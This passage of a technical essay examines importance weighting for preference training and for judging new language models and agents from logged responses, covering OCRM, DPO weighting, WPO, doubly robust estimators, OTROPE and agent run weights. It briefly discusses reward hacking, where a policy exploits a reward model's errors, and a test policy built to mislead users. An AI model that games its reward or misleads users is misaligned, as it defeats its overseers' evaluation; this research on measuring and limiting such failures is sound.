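| 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.007 |
| 0.05 | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.9 × 10⁻²² |

The true figures are lower if the models differ more on some prompts than on others, because both responses to those prompts then have uneven weights.

Preference training also moves a model much further than a few updates do. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a run that settled at a KL divergence of about 30 per response, or 60 per pair. Exact weights would require about 10²⁶ comparisons by the e^KL rule. Ackermann and colleagues had 278,496, enough for a divergence of only about 6 per response.

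The case for weighting also depends on the reward model being imperfect. If it could represent human preferences exactly and had unlimited data, it would learn them from the old pairs without any weights. Ackermann and colleagues assume that it can't represent them exactly, so the best fit to the early model's responses differs from the best fit to the current model's. Weighting makes the reward model prioritize fitting text the current model is likely to write, even if it then fits other text less well.

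*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) avoids the doubled variance by estimating how often the new policy's response would beat one from the old policy, so only one response in each pair needs a weight. It also combines the weighted comparisons with a preference model's predictions, which makes the estimate less sensitive to errors in either.

### A reweighted reward model

Ackermann and colleagues' method, off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), trains the language model on 100,000 samples, retrains the reward model on the old comparisons with new weights, and then continues training the language model. The KL penalty normally keeps the model close to its starting point, but OCRM changes it to keep the model close to the latest version.

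The weights they use are almost equal. Instead of w, they use

[w / (0.9 + 0.1w)]^0.001

which can never exceed 1.0023, however much more likely a pair has become. A pair that has become 10²⁰ times less likely still has a weight of 0.955. Ackermann and colleagues compare this to taking the geometric mean of the token ratios in their 106-token chatbot responses. That would require an exponent of about 0.009 on each sequence ratio, so their weights are even flatter.

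The next table shows the share of responses that beat a reference answer. Standard training uses PPO for every model except the largest, which uses GRPO. OCRM uses three rounds.

| Task | Model | Standard training | OCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summarising Reddit posts | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summarising Reddit posts | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
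| Summarising Reddit posts | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Short chatbot answers | Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chatbot answers | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Weights this flat are unlikely to explain the large gains in summarisation. In an ablation with one run per method, standard training reached a win rate of 59.6%. Changing only the KL penalty raised this to 67.5%, while the full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting the model move further from its starting point. Strengthening the weights by raising the exponent from 0.001 to 0.03 had no consistent effect, with win rates varying between 70.0% and 74.3%.

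The most useful control would be to retrain the reward model with equal weights. A second reward model trained on the same data may make different mistakes from the first, and so penalise outputs that the language model had learned to produce by exploiting the first model's mistakes. This effect alone could produce the remaining gain.

Ackermann and colleagues did use exact weights in a toy problem, where each "response" was a point in a two-dimensional square. Retraining a small reward model with these weights made it more accurate near the current policy, and the policy then came close to the best possible reward. Reweighting works when the weights are manageable, and the paper's theoretical error bound is also useful only then, because it grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. With 278,496 comparisons and 95% confidence, the bound becomes uninformative once that weight passes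 about 200. A pair in which each response has become 15 times more likely has a weight of 225.

### Weighting a direct preference objective

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It defines the reward of a response y as β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). Here π_ref is the model before preference training, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model π close to it. Substituting this reward into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss.

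Nguyen and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by the product of the two sequence ratios, up to a cap. (Their formula takes the larger of the product and the cap, but the text makes clear they mean the smaller.) A cap of about 2.7 worked best in their summarisation tests. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and, separately, on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. On the Anthropic data, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 71.1% with DPO to 74.0% with the weights, averaged over three seeds. After training on UltraFeedback, the win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose from 5.8% to 6.3%, but a rival method without importance weights reached 6.9%.

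These weights would not correct the distribution even without a cap, because their denominator is the probability under Nguyen and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama model, but other models generated the responses in both datasets. At the start of training, the current model is identical to this Llama model, so every pair has a weight of 1, including pairs that the Llama model would almost never generate.

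The weights fall during training. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) explains that DPO can widen the gap between two responses by making both less likely, if the probability of the rejected one falls further. Both ratios then drop below 1, and the pair loses influence. Nguyen and colleagues observed this fall and compared its effect to stopping training early. Their method prevented the decline that occurred with DPO in long runs with a small β. But if the reference model had generated the responses, an average weight well below 1 would be a sign of poor coverage.

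An earlier method, weighted preference optimisation (*WPO*; Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), weights each pair by π(y⁺)π(y⁻), without using the behaviour policy. This product is proportional to how often the pair would turn up if the current model generated pairs at random and kept only those already in the dataset. WPO treats the weight as a constant when computing the gradient, because otherwise training could lower the loss simply by making both responses less likely.

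Ackermann and colleagues object that this is correct only if the behaviour policy wrote every response equally often. Suppose it gave 90% of its answers in one style and 10% in another, while the current model uses both equally. If individual answers are equally likely under the current model, WPO gives them all the same weight, and the first style still makes up 90% of the training data. Dividing each answer's weight by its probability under the behaviour policy would give the two styles equal total weight.

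In practice, Zhou and colleagues also replace each response's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities. If two 100-token responses have means of 0.8 and 0.7, the first is about 630,000 times more likely, but its weight is only 14% larger. Their default version divides each token's probability by the average probability of the tokens the model would sample at that point, so that the model's uncertainty about a prompt does not lower the weight.

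The WPO experiments used two models, each trained on 63,000 UltraFeedback comparisons with five seeds. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a model's responses are preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's, here adjusted for length. WPO raised this win rate from DPO's 20.6% to 24.4% for Mistral-7B and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-8B. Weighting by the rejected response alone gave about the same improvement, while weighting by the preferred response alone usually did worse than ordinary DPO.

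A true correction would need both ratios, so this result suggests that WPO helps mainly by reducing the influence of bad responses that the model would not write anyway. TOPR and DeepSeek's mask do something similar in reinforcement learning. Down-weighting such responses is a sensible way to train, but it does not show that the weighted pairs resemble pairs from the current model.

### New responses and new labels

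Zhou and colleagues' results also show how much new responses can help. For each prompt, they generated five responses with the model they were about to train, added one from GPT-4 Turbo, and had GPT-4 Turbo score all six. With this data, unweighted DPO reached 37.9% for Mistral and 44.2% for Llama. The new data added about 16 or 17 points, compared with 4 to 6 from reweighting the old data. Some of that gain may come from using GPT-4 Turbo to write and score responses. Using only the model's own responses helped Llama but not Mistral, whose responses the researchers considered too poor to learn from.

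*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) likewise found that DPO with new responses in each round consistently beat DPO on a fixed dataset. A preference model fitted to the old comparisons labels the new responses, so the policy update doesn't need importance weights. However, the preference model has to label text that differs from the text it was fitted to.

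New human labels would address that problem, but they cost money. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, update the reward model and the language model as choices arrive. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their system matched conventional training on a fixed set of 200,000. By extrapolation, they expect a thousandfold reduction at a million labels. The method also estimates the reward model's uncertainty and chooses informative comparisons, so the tenfold reduction is not due to fresh responses alone.

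OCRM needs no new labels and little extra computation. Three rounds took 653 minutes on eight processors, compared with 549 for standard training. Ackermann and colleagues describe new human comparisons as slow and costly, but they did not measure how many would produce the same gain. Based on the table above, if the weights were exact, their 278,496 old comparisons would be worth roughly 1,900 new ones with σ = 0.05 and 1,000-token responses, and almost none at a KL divergence of 30 per response. In the second case, a developer would do better to collect even a small new set.

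### Errors in the reward estimate

These experiments provide little evidence of whether people would prefer the resulting models. Ackermann and colleagues used an eight-billion-parameter reward model instead of people to label the comparisons and judge the results. They repeated one experiment with GPT-4.1 nano in both roles, and OCRM raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%. In each case, the same model did both jobs, so the tests cannot detect an error that affects both its labels and its judgments. In Nguyen and colleagues' summarisation tests, the stand-in judge's choices matched 75.2% of the human choices in a validation set.

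The eight-billion-parameter judge also always chose the response it scored higher, whereas people disagree and make mistakes. Mistakes matter more when weights are uneven, because one wrong label on a heavily weighted pair can outweigh thousands of correct ones. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) tests weighted reward models on real human preferences, but it weights comparisons to suit a chosen target dataset, not the output of a later policy.

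Reward model errors matter most on responses the later model favours. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that training with a KL penalty aims at a policy proportional to π_ref(y) e^(R(y)/β). With β = 0.05, overrating a response by 0.1 makes it about 7.4 times more likely under that policy. A reward model can therefore be accurate on average over the early model's responses and still steer training towards the few it overrates. If the later model has learned to invent convincing sources and the early model never did, the old comparisons contain no judgments of this habit, and reweighting them cannot add any.

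Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to limit the damage without the old comparisons. They ask how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to reverse the sign of a response's advantage. For a response with advantage A, the answer is

|A| / ‖h − h̄‖

where h is the list of numbers that the reward model's earlier layers compute for the response, and h̄ is the average of these lists over the group. Responses with a small value count less in the update, since a slight error in the reward model could mean that training reinforces a bad answer. In tests on summarisation and chatbot tasks, again with a reward model standing in for people, this method had the highest win rate in most settings. However, Ono and colleagues' measure considers changes only to the final layer. If the earlier layers represent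 an invented source in the same way as a real one, the reward model can be wrong about it and still appear robust.

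## Judging a new model from another model's logged responses

A developer with a deployed model often has thousands of its responses on file, some with grades from experts or reactions from users. Before releasing a new model, the developer wants to know what average grade it would get. The developer can estimate this by reweighting the logged responses according to how much more likely the new model is to write them than the old one was. Alternatively, the new model can answer the same prompts and a cheap AI judge can grade the answers.

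### The case for logs and the case for fresh responses

*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) gives the usual reasons for working from logs. Human grades take time and money, so they tend to lag behind the newest models, and testing a new model on real users can be costly or unsafe. Working from logs also has a theoretical justification, because the reweighted average is unbiased when coverage is full and the probabilities are correct, whatever the grades measure. Logs can also contain outcomes that a developer can't reproduce in private, such as whether a model's advice solved a user's problem.

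Even supporters of these estimates usually don't want them to replace live tests. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites two industry studies, one on payment processing, that both recommend using logs to weed out bad candidates before a live test.

Landesberg and Narayan argue for generating fresh responses from the new model. A language model can answer old prompts in private at little cost, whereas methods for reweighting logs usually assume that nobody can run the new policy. Grading is expensive, so they have a cheap judge score every fresh response and use a small set of trusted grades to correct its scores. This method needs no importance weights and doesn't require the logs to cover the new model's likely responses, but the estimate depends on the accuracy of the corrected scores.

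### Four estimators

Let y₁, …, y_N be the logged responses, f(yᵢ) the trusted grade of yᵢ, and wᵢ its sequence ratio. Let ỹ₁, …, ỹ_M be fresh responses from the new model, and f̂ the grade predicted from the judge's score.

| Estimator | Formula |
|---|---|
| Inverse-propensity | (1/N) Σ wᵢ f(yᵢ) |
| Self-normalised | Σ wᵢ f(yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ |
| Direct | (1/M) Σ f̂(ỹⱼ) |
| Doubly robust | (1/M) Σ f̂(ỹⱼ) + (1/N) Σ wᵢ (f(yᵢ) − f̂(yᵢ)) |

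The inverse-propensity estimator is the ordinary importance-sampling estimator under another name. A propensity is the probability with which the old policy chose an action.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct one and uses the logs to correct the judge's average error. If the evaluator has only approximate weights ŵ, the bias is

E over μ of (ŵ − w)(f − f̂)

The doubly robust estimator is so named because its bias is zero if either the weights or the judge's predictions are exactly right. A good judge also reduces the variance, because the weights multiply only the judge's errors instead of the full grades.

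The four responses from the first example had scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 and weights of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 7.2. Suppose the judge predicts scores of 0.85, 0.75, 0.6 and 0.3 for them, and an average of 0.40 for the new model's fresh responses. The weighted correction is −0.18, almost all of it from response D, so the doubly robust estimate is 0.22. Without weights, the judge's four errors cancel and the estimate stays at 0.40. Prediction-powered inference, a popular way to combine a few human grades with many AI grades, uses this unweighted correction. Xiang and colleagues point out that it is biased whenever the judge's average error differs between the two models.

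### The Arena benchmark

Landesberg and Narayan compared 13 versions of these estimators on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the logged responses. The other four policies were the same model with a new random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a model instructed to confuse and mislead the user. GPT-5 supplied the trusted grades, and GPT-4.1 nano, which cost about a sixteenth as much, was the judge.

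The researchers calibrated the judge by fitting a curve from its scores to the trusted grades, which run from 0 to 1. The curve never falls as the score rises, and its average prediction equals the average grade in the labelled sample. A second version also accounts for response length, because judges often favour long answers. The researchers varied the sample size and the share of responses with trusted grades, and repeated every combination with 50 random seeds, for 16,250 runs in total. The table shows six of the estimators, with interval widths calculated from their typical standard errors.

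| Estimator | Pairs of models ranked correctly | Width of 95% interval | Intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, raw judge scores | 90.9% | 0.02 | 0% |
| Direct, calibrated with length | 94.4% | 0.03 | 86% |
| Self-normalised, raw weights | 38.3% | 0.71 | 98% |
| Inverse-propensity, stabilised weights | 47.1% | 0.38 | 99% |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 78.3% | 0.15 | 99% |
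| Doubly robust, stabilised weights, calibrated with length | 94.1% | 0.09 | 99% |

The self-normalised intervals contained the true value 98% of the time because they covered most of the scale, which also made them useless for choosing between models. Only 38% of pairs were ranked correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A few unlucky pairs could account for the difference, because five policies make only ten pairs and all the runs drew on the same responses.

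The direct method ranked well even with raw judge scores, so most of its advantage came from using fresh responses. Calibration mattered more for the estimated grades themselves, cutting the typical error from 0.083 to about 0.025. The raw scores gave narrow intervals, none of which contained the right value. Refitting the calibration curve on resampled data, with a correction for bias, raised the calibrated method's coverage to about 95%. Using all the prompts, with trusted grades for 5% of responses, the direct method ranked 99% of pairs correctly at a fourteenth of the cost of having GPT-5 grade everything.

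### Coverage as an explanation

The next table shows how uneven the weights were. "Stabilised" refers to a procedure that Landesberg and Narayan designed to make them more even.

| New model | Raw ESS | Stabilised ESS | Target-typicality coverage | Factor on the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new seed | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% | 1.9 |
| Different system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% | 60.5 |
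| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% | 23.8 |
| Unhelpful model | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% | 37.6 |

Taken at face value, the raw figures mean that the 4,961 logged responses were only as informative as 20 to 35 fresh ones for each model that really differed. Having GPT-5 grade 50 fresh responses from each model would have been more informative than reweighting the whole log.

The researchers expected stabilisation to solve the problem, but the ranking accuracy of the inverse-propensity estimator was still only 47%. They blame coverage. Let 𝒯 be the set of responses that the new model typically writes. Suppose the new model's responses fall in 𝒯 with probability α and the logged model's with probability β. Then

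E over μ of w², counting only responses in 𝒯 = (α² / β) × (1 + χ²)

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two models' distributions within 𝒯. Suppose also that repeated grades of the same response have a standard deviation of at least σ. The standard error of the inverse-propensity estimate is then at least

σ × (α / √β) × √(1 + χ²) / √N

The proof counts only the variance from noisy grading, so the bound is zero for a grader who always gives the same response the same grade.

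To estimate β, they average surprisal, a token's negative log-probability under the new model, over each response. They define 𝒯 as the responses whose average surprisal is below the 90th percentile for the new model's own output, so α is 0.9. Target-typicality coverage is the share of logged responses that fall in 𝒯. They advise against relying on logs if coverage is below 70%, a threshold chosen so that about 5,000 prompts could reveal a difference of 0.02 between models.

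Poor coverage explains less of the loss than the name of the bound suggests. The coverage term α/√β is 2.1 for the 405B model, 1.8 for the unhelpful one and 1.3 for the different system prompt. If the factors in the table are the full product from the bound, the remaining factor of roughly 12 to 47 comes from √(1 + χ²), which measures how uneven the weights are within the typical region. The different system prompt had the best coverage of the three but the largest factor.

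The measure can also miss a serious gap. In the earlier example, the new model refuses half the time and the old one refuses once in a thousand. If refusals are short and predictable, they all fall below the surprisal threshold. If 80% of the other responses do too, coverage is about 80%, which is enough to pass the test even though the logs contain almost no refusals.

A simulation with exact probabilities confirmed that coverage falls with length. For the two larger policy differences, coverage dropped from over 80% at 25 tokens to below 1% at 400, and the error of the inverse-propensity estimate grew from about 0.02 to about 0.5. The direct method's error stayed near 0.01. So correct weights alone would not make logs good evidence about long responses.

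### Flattened weights as another explanation

The bound cannot explain the poor ranking with *stabilised* weights, because its proof assumes exact weights. Stabilisation may instead have caused the poor ranking by making the weights so nearly equal that every estimate ended up close to the logged model's own average. This is an inference from the procedure, not a finding of Landesberg and Narayan.

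Stabilisation first replaces the weights with smoother ones that depend only on the judge's score and either rise or fall with it. It then mixes these candidates with a constant weight of 1, in the proportions that minimise the variance of the weighted rewards. This criterion ignores bias, so it often favours nearly constant weights. By default, a last step shrinks the weights towards 1 until their variance is at most 1, which guarantees an ESS of at least 50%, however different the two models are.

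If the weights average 1, the estimate differs from the logged model's average by the covariance between weights and grades, which can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. For the unhelpful model, an ESS of 84.6% means the weights have a standard deviation of 0.43. Grades between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.75 also have a standard deviation of at most 0.43, so the estimate could fall at most 0.18 below the logged model's average. With a more realistic standard deviation of 0.2 for the grades, the limit is 0.09. The researchers put the unhelpful model's true average at about 0.48, which is 0.27 below the others' average of around 0.75. If these figures are right, no estimate with such even weights could have reached the correct value.

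The ranking results fit this explanation. Four of the ten pairs include the unhelpful model, which gave deliberately misleading answers. A method that always ranked this model last and guessed on the other six pairs would score 70% on average, so a method that scored 47% often failed to identify it as the worse model.

Stabilisation cut the typical error from 0.160 to 0.025, about as low as the direct method's. But this figure excludes the unhelpful model, and the remaining models had such similar true averages that reporting the logged model's average for all of them would also have given a small error.

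Poor coverage and flattening may both have contributed. The exact weights had collapsed, and the repair removed most of the information that distinguished one target from another. To check, the researchers could rerun the procedure without the constant candidate and the variance limit and measure how far each estimate moves from the logged model's average.

### Noisy probabilities and AI graders

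Faulty probabilities complicate all these results. They probably caused the identical model's low raw ESS. That model's target-typicality coverage was also too low, at 79.6% instead of the 90% that the definition implies. The researchers obtained the probabilities from the only hosting company they found that could reliably score finished text. They acknowledge they can't separate the effect of these errors from that of poor coverage. Running the models on their own hardware, with more exact arithmetic, would help separate the two.

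The benchmark is also a weak test of doubly robust estimation. The textbook correction compares trusted grades with the judge's predictions. Here, the correction compared two predictions from the judge's score, one from a curve fitted to all the labelled data and one from a curve fitted to part of it. These usually differ very little, so with stabilised weights the estimator was almost the same as the direct method. With raw weights, a few huge values amplified the small differences and made the rankings worse.

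The direct method also has an important weakness. Its calibration curve, fitted to the logged model's responses, overrated the unhelpful model by 0.31. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend collecting 50 to 200 trusted grades for each new model and testing whether the judge's average error is zero. The unhelpful model failed this test and the other three passed. But errors can cancel in an average. If the judge overrates 2% of responses by 0.5 and underrates the rest by 0.01, its average error is almost zero, even though the overrated responses may be the dangerous ones.

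GPT-5's grades are only a substitute for human judgment. If GPT-5 and the cheaper judge both overrate confident falsehoods, calibrating one to the other won't reveal it. The documentation for the researchers' software, *CJE*, describes the benchmark as a comparison with a reference model, not with people. It also reports a test against doctors' grades of medical responses, where two AI judges were overconfident by 24.5 and 13.0 percentage points. After calibration with 5% of the doctors' grades, the estimates came within about two points of the full result, but this was a single retrospective run. The current software no longer reweights logged responses and directs users who want to do that to an old version.

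### Reweighting a coarser choice

Logs are more useful when the new policy changes only a small decision. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluates policies that choose a tool and a style for each turn of a conversation. The weight is the new policy's probability of that choice divided by the old policy's, so it does not depend on the wording of the reply. The researchers capped the weights at 50, and at most 0.29% exceeded the cap. However, the pilot had only 23 sessions, classifiers had to estimate the old policy's probabilities, and the estimates apply to single turns, not whole conversations.

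Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, sort texts into a small number of codes, each standing for a broad strategy, and learn from the logs which code to choose. Their policy picks a code and then samples responses from the old model until one has that code. Because the old model still writes the text, the value estimated for the choice of codes also applies to the responses.

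This no longer holds if a new model does the writing. The estimate is then wrong by

Σ over codes c of π(c) × (new model's average grade within c − old model's average grade within c)

Suppose two models give medical advice equally often, but the new model's advice is worse. If all medical advice is assigned a single code, that code's weight is 1 and the estimate does not reflect the difference.

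### Matching responses by meaning

Xiang and colleagues use finer distinctions than codes but still avoid sequence ratios. They first prove that the doubly robust estimator can fail when these ratios collapse. Suppose the judge underrates every response by 0.1, and the average weight in a sample is at most 0.03 with probability 95%. In those samples, the correction is at most 0.003, so nearly all of the judge's error remains. Because the weights average 1 in the long run, they must be very large in the other 5% of samples. By their formula, the estimate has a standard deviation of at least 0.42. The correction would return to its proper size if it were divided by the sum of the weights, but it would still depend on a few responses.

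Their method, OTROPE, uses a separate model to turn each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then looks for weights vᵢ on the labelled responses that make them resemble the new model's responses as closely as possible. If cᵢⱼ is the distance between labelled response i and fresh response j, OTROPE solves

minimise Σ Γᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ, subject to Σ over j of Γᵢⱼ = vᵢ and Σ over i of Γᵢⱼ = 1/M

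Here Γᵢⱼ is the amount of weight that moves from i to j. This is an optimal transport problem, but the weights vᵢ are free, so it has a simple solution: match each fresh response to the nearest labelled one. The weight vᵢ is the share of fresh responses that match response i. (In practice, a smoothing term spreads each match over several neighbours.) The estimate is

(1/M) Σ f̂(ỹⱼ) + Σ vᵢ (f(yᵢ) − f̂(yᵢ))

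In effect, OTROPE assumes that the judge makes the same error on each fresh response as on its nearest labelled neighbour.

The tests of OTROPE used human preferences from Chatbot Arena and from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The task was to estimate how often people would prefer the target's responses to those of a pool of opponents. The estimates in the table used a weighted combination of small AI judges, and the errors are averages over ten repetitions.

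| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers (RewardBench 2) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (RewardBench 2) | GPT-4 (Arena) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (Arena) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.263 | 0.273 | 0.414 | 0.272 |
| Doubly robust | 0.129 | 0.125 | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.105 | 0.139 | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| OTROPE | 0.071 | 0.103 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 as sole judge | 0.164 | 0.159 | 0.153 | 0.228 |

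The first two rows use estimated sequence ratios because the models' token probabilities were unavailable. The researchers estimated each ratio with a classifier trained to tell the two sources apart. The importance-sampling errors were large but hardly varied between repetitions, with standard deviations of at most 0.008. That suggests bias, which may have come from the classifier. The experiment doesn't show how well exact ratios would have worked.

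OTROPE's lead is clearer on Chatbot Arena than on RewardBench 2, where its errors had standard deviations of 0.046 and 0.077, larger than its lead over the next best method. The results also depend heavily on the choice of embedding. When the researchers replaced the embeddings with simple word statistics, the error of prediction-powered inference for GPT-4 fell from 0.086 to 0.028, a larger change than OTROPE's original advantage. Prediction-powered inference uses no matching, but the embeddings also affect how the small judges are combined.

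In theory, OTROPE can also need many labels. Part of its error bound shrinks like N^(−1/d₀), where N is the number of labelled responses and d₀ is roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary. With ten such directions, halving this part of the bound takes about a thousand times as many labelled responses.

### Similar answers that differ in harm

OTROPE's main guarantee assumes that the judge's error, r, changes smoothly with the embedding:

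|r(u) − r(v)| ≤ L × ‖u − v‖

The error from imperfect matching is then at most L times the average distance between matched responses. Xiang and colleagues argue that answers with similar meanings should lead to similar errors. This assumption is reasonable for general quality but risky for safety, where one detail can make an otherwise good answer dangerous.

Suppose an older model correctly recommends 500 milligrams of a drug, and a new model recommends 5,000 milligrams in nearly the same words. A judge that doesn't check doses scores both answers 0.9, while an expert scores the old answer 0.9 and the new one 0. OTROPE matches the new answer to the old one, on which the judge made no error, so the estimate stays at 0.9. If the two embeddings are 0.02 apart, L must be at least 0.9/0.02 = 45. With an average matching distance of 0.1, the guarantee then allows an error of up to 4.5, even though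 scores only range from 0 to 1. The same problem could arise with code that differs only in one insecure line.

If the old model never wrote the wrong dose, exact sequence ratios would also fail to estimate the harm, but an average weight well below 1 could give a warning. OTROPE's weights always add up to 1, so they can't give this warning, and the short distances would suggest an excellent match.

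Experts could catch the error by grading some of the new model's answers, which the developer already has to generate for both OTROPE and the direct method. If one answer in 20 contains the wrong dose, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one such answer.

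## Judging agents from logged multi-step runs

A language-model agent writes a command, receives the result from a tool or website, and uses that result to choose its next command. Developers can't test a new agent just by having it answer old prompts, because each action affects what the agent sees next. Live runs cost money, and some actions, such as sending an email, are hard to undo. Using logs from an earlier agent avoids both problems, but a single importance weight then has to account for every step in a run.

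### The weight of a run

Let o₁ be the first observation, such as a task description. At step t, the agent writes some reasoning zₜ and an action aₜ, and the environment returns the next observation. If hₜ is everything in the run so far, a run of T steps has probability

P(o₁) × Π over t of π(zₜ, aₜ | hₜ) × P(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

The old and new agents face the same environment, so the factors written P are equal for both and cancel in the ratio. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, start from this cancellation. It leaves

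w = Π over t of π(zₜ, aₜ | hₜ) / μ(zₜ, aₜ | hₜ)

The evaluator therefore doesn't need to know how the environment works, as long as the environment hasn't changed. If a shopping site has reordered its search results since the old agent used it, the factors no longer cancel.

The importance weight is a product of ratios, one for every token the agent wrote, including reasoning that users never see. A run of 50 steps with 200 tokens each therefore has 10,000 ratios in its weight. By the lognormal calculation, a thousand such logged runs are worth about 18 fresh ones if σ is 0.02, and practically none if σ is 0.05.

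If 180 of the 200 tokens in each step are reasoning, multiplying only the ratios of the 20 command tokens would evaluate a hybrid agent that reasons like the old model and writes commands like the new one. This would leave 1,000 ratios and an effective sample size of 67% or 8%. But if the new model's main improvement is better reasoning, the estimate would not reflect it.

### Treating equivalent commands as one action

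Many differences between commands don't affect what the commands do. On a Unix system, "ls -la" and "ls -al" both list the files in a folder. Suppose the old agent writes the first version 45% of the time and the second 5% of the time, and the new agent does the reverse. If the evaluator treats the two versions as separate actions, their weights are 0.11 and 9. If it counts them as one action, each agent takes that action half the time, and the action's weight is 1.

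Xie, He and colleagues (2026), in *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove in general that the ratio for a group of equivalent histories is the average of their individual ratios over the histories that the behaviour policy produces. Merging equivalent histories removes the variation in ratios within each group. If the final score depends only on the group, merging leaves the expected estimate unchanged and cannot increase the variance.

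Merging actions helps less when the two agents often choose different kinds of action. If the log-ratios of merged actions typically deviate by 0.1 per step, s² is 0.5 after 50 steps and the effective sample size is 61%. The effective sample size falls to about 1% at 0.3 per step and 0.0004% at 0.5.

To use merged actions, an evaluator needs the total probability of each group under both agents. Calculating it exactly is impossible because it requires summing over every line of reasoning and every wording that leads to the same action. The evaluator could instead estimate these probabilities by sampling each model 100 times at every logged step. For an action with a probability of one half, each estimate would be off by about 10% and their ratio by about 14%. Over 50 steps, these errors would typically make the weight wrong by a factor of about 2.7. The sampling would also take 10,000 model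 calls per logged run, enough for 200 complete new runs.

Merging also requires that the rest of the run doesn't depend on which member of the group occurred. Language-model agents often violate this condition because their earlier text stays in the context. Two lines of reasoning may lead to the same command, but if the agent blames the parser for a bug in one of them, it is more likely to edit the parser later. In that case, multiplying the group ratios again evaluates a hybrid that chooses actions like the new agent but words them like the old one.

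On a simulator of sepsis treatment, Xie and colleagues' method reduced the typical error of the self-normalised estimator from 0.291 to 0.057. A patient's state in that simulator is a short list of variables, which makes many histories truly equivalent. For language models that rank items, the researchers make histories equivalent by showing the model its earlier choices in a fixed order, which they acknowledge can change the system under test. An agent's developer could similarly delete old reasoning and rewrite past commands in a standard form, but would then have to deploy the agent with the same changes.

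Someone also has to decide which commands are equivalent. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes using a second language model, or a classifier with expert-defined categories, to sort an agent's outputs by meaning. Treating different commands as equivalent could hide serious harm. For example, "rm -r ./tmp" deletes a folder inside the current one, while "rm -r /tmp" deletes a folder that the whole system shares.

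### Weighting only a few choices

The grouping is easier if the agent makes only a small choice at each step. Saito and Joachims (2022) developed the single-step version in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*. Their estimator weights an action by its features, such as a film's genre. It is unbiased if the action affects the reward only through those features and the old policy covers all the feature values that the new one produces. They also found that leaving out a relevant feature can make the estimate more accurate by reducing the variance more than it increases the squared bias.

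The health-coaching study from the previous section applies this idea to an agent. At each turn, the agent chooses a tool (web search, running code, email or none) and a style (concise or detailed), which gives eight combinations.

Seven students rated 280 turns. Always using a tool scored lower than never using one on tool success and engagement (0.229 against 0.328) and slightly lower on satisfaction. But it scored higher (0.304 against 0.044) on a combined measure that weights these components differently depending on a user's health literacy. The ranking therefore depends on how one combines the rewards. The 95% intervals for the combined scores also overlap, and the data are too few to settle the ranking.

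The estimates in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* apply only to single turns, so each weight corrects for the current choice but not for the conversation that led to it. If constant tool use made users impatient by the tenth turn, the estimates would not show it. Token ratios have the same limitation. Correcting for the whole conversation would require multiplying the weights across turns. If the old agent used a tool on half its turns, only one ten-turn conversation in 1,024 would match a policy that always uses one, and the study had 23 sessions.

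Weights can therefore still collapse when each choice is among only a few options. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026), a language model chose among 25 combinations of drug and fluid doses every four hours. The researchers designed the system so that they could calculate its choice probabilities exactly. A separate model writes an explanation only after the treatment is chosen, so the explanation cannot affect the choice and is not part of the weight. Even so, they warn that multiplying the ratios over a whole hospital stay can concentrate the weight on a few stays.

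Using a doubly robust estimator, Pei and colleagues estimate that their policy would score 0.214 higher on their outcome scale than the doctors who treated the patients. A second method, which relies on a learned value model, agrees with this estimate. If a few hospital stays carry most of the weight, however, the weighted correction adds little reliable information to the doubly robust estimator's own value model, and the agreement is weaker evidence. The study used old hospital records and could not check the estimate on new patients.

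### Replaying a log after changing the model

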